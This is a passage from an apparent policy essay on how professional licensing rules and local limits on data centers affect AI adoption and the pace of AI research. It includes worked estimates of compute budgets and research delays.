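Groups outside the AI industry can also use regulation to limit where people use AI. A radiologist who might lose a career has a stronger reason to lobby than a patient who might save $50 on a scan. Established businesses have similar reasons to resist a cheaper service. Each group only needs to win the rule that covers its own work.

In August 2025, Illinois banned companies from offering therapy by chatbot, though licensed therapists may use AI for paperwork. The state's association of social workers supported the law. It had a public-interest reason, since chatbots had given some distressed people dangerous advice, but the law also protects social workers from a cheap competitor.

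The legal profession already has rules against practicing law without a license. In 2023 the company DoNotPay planned to have an AI system tell a defendant in traffic court what to argue. It dropped the plan after its chief executive said state bar officials had threatened him with prosecution.

Truck drivers have had less success. The Teamsters union backed a California bill to require a trained human in every heavy self-driving truck. The legislature passed versions of it in 2023 and 2024, and Governor Newsom vetoed both.

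Professions may get little protection from new federal laws, because AI companies have many chances to stop them and AI might benefit so many people that no broad coalition forms against it. But state licensing boards, often run by working members of the profession, can sometimes protect it without a new law by interpreting old ones broadly. In North Carolina, a board made up mostly of dentists told non-dentists to stop whitening teeth. The US Supreme Court ruled in 2015 that such a board could be liable under antitrust law unless the state actively supervised it.

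Dickinson would rely on general law instead of special rules for AI. Under his approach, an injured patient could sue for negligence and a deceived customer for fraud, whether or not a computer had given the advice. This would let AI into more occupations and give professions fewer ways to exclude competitors. It would also mean waiting until someone was harmed, which is a serious drawback in medicine.

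Licensing rules may change who pays for AI more than how much people use it. If only licensed therapists can offer therapy, developers can sell software to the therapists. An AI company might even welcome these rules. It could promise legislators that it won't replace lawyers, ask them in return not to restrict its training runs, and sell its products to law firms.

### From lost customers to slower research

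Slower adoption could eventually slow AI development. If hospitals and law firms buy less AI, developers earn less, and they may then buy fewer chips and do less research. Each step weakens the effect, and investors can cancel it or make it much larger.

To see how much they matter, suppose a developer has $40 billion a year in revenue and $20 billion from investors, and spends all of it on research computing. Suppose rules in several professions then cost it a tenth of its revenue. The table again uses Gan's assumption about research compute.

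| What happens | Revenue | From investors | Compute budget | Arrival of a capability 24 months away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protective rules | $40 billion | $20 billion | $60 billion | 24 months |
| Rules cut revenue by a tenth | $36 billion | $20 billion | $56 billion | 24.8 months |
| Investors replace the lost revenue | $36 billion | $24 billion | $60 billion | 24 months |
| Investors lose confidence and halve their funding | $36 billion | $10 billion | $46 billion | 27.4 months |

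The lost revenue alone causes a delay of less than a month. In the last row the delay is more than three months, mostly because of the investors' reaction. Real developers also spend money on salaries and serving customers, so these figures exaggerate how directly sales pay for research. Serving fewer customers would also free some chips for research.

Investors pay for what they expect AI to earn over many years. Anthropic's record share sale came more than a year after Illinois banned AI therapy, so a few local bans clearly did not deter its investors. They might react differently if the largest states closed medicine, law and finance to AI, because much of the expected profit comes from work that professionals do now. States have not done this yet, so occupational protection has probably had almost no effect on the pace of AI development.

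### Local limits on data centers

Limits on data centers affect computing power directly, whatever customers or investors do, and the industry has often failed to prevent them. In December 2025, for example, the city council of Chandler, Arizona, voted 7 to 0 against a proposed AI data center. Former US senator Kyrsten Sinema had lobbied for it and warned the council that the federal government would soon override local decisions.

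Residents who oppose a data center usually worry about electricity bills, water, noise and land, not about powerful AI. They have more leverage over local officials than critics of AI have in Washington, because a council member can lose an election over a single data center. The issue has since reached national politics. In an NBC exit poll cited by Lau and colleagues, more than half of voters in the 2026 midterms said AI and data centers weighed heavily on their choice. Many winning candidates for state office had promised to act on data centers.

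A local refusal often moves a project instead of ending it. In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, unanimously refused to annex land for a large data center known as Project Blue. The developer then pursued the project outside the city limits, with a cooling system that would use much less water.

Even a real delay at one site slows research only slightly. If a developer gets a tenth less computing power than it planned for six months, its research runs about 5 percent slower under Gan's assumption, and it loses about nine days. A national pause, which Senator Bernie Sanders proposed in December 2025, would matter far more. If a pause kept a developer's computing power flat for a year in which it would have doubled, its research at the end of that year would run at about 71 percent of the speed it would have reached without the pause.

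Companies could avoid part of that loss by building abroad or by putting better chips in the data centers they already own. Upgrading chips would favor incumbents, since a start-up has no data centers to upgrade. Opponents of data centers may therefore end up protecting the largest AI companies from new competitors, although those companies lobbied against the limits.
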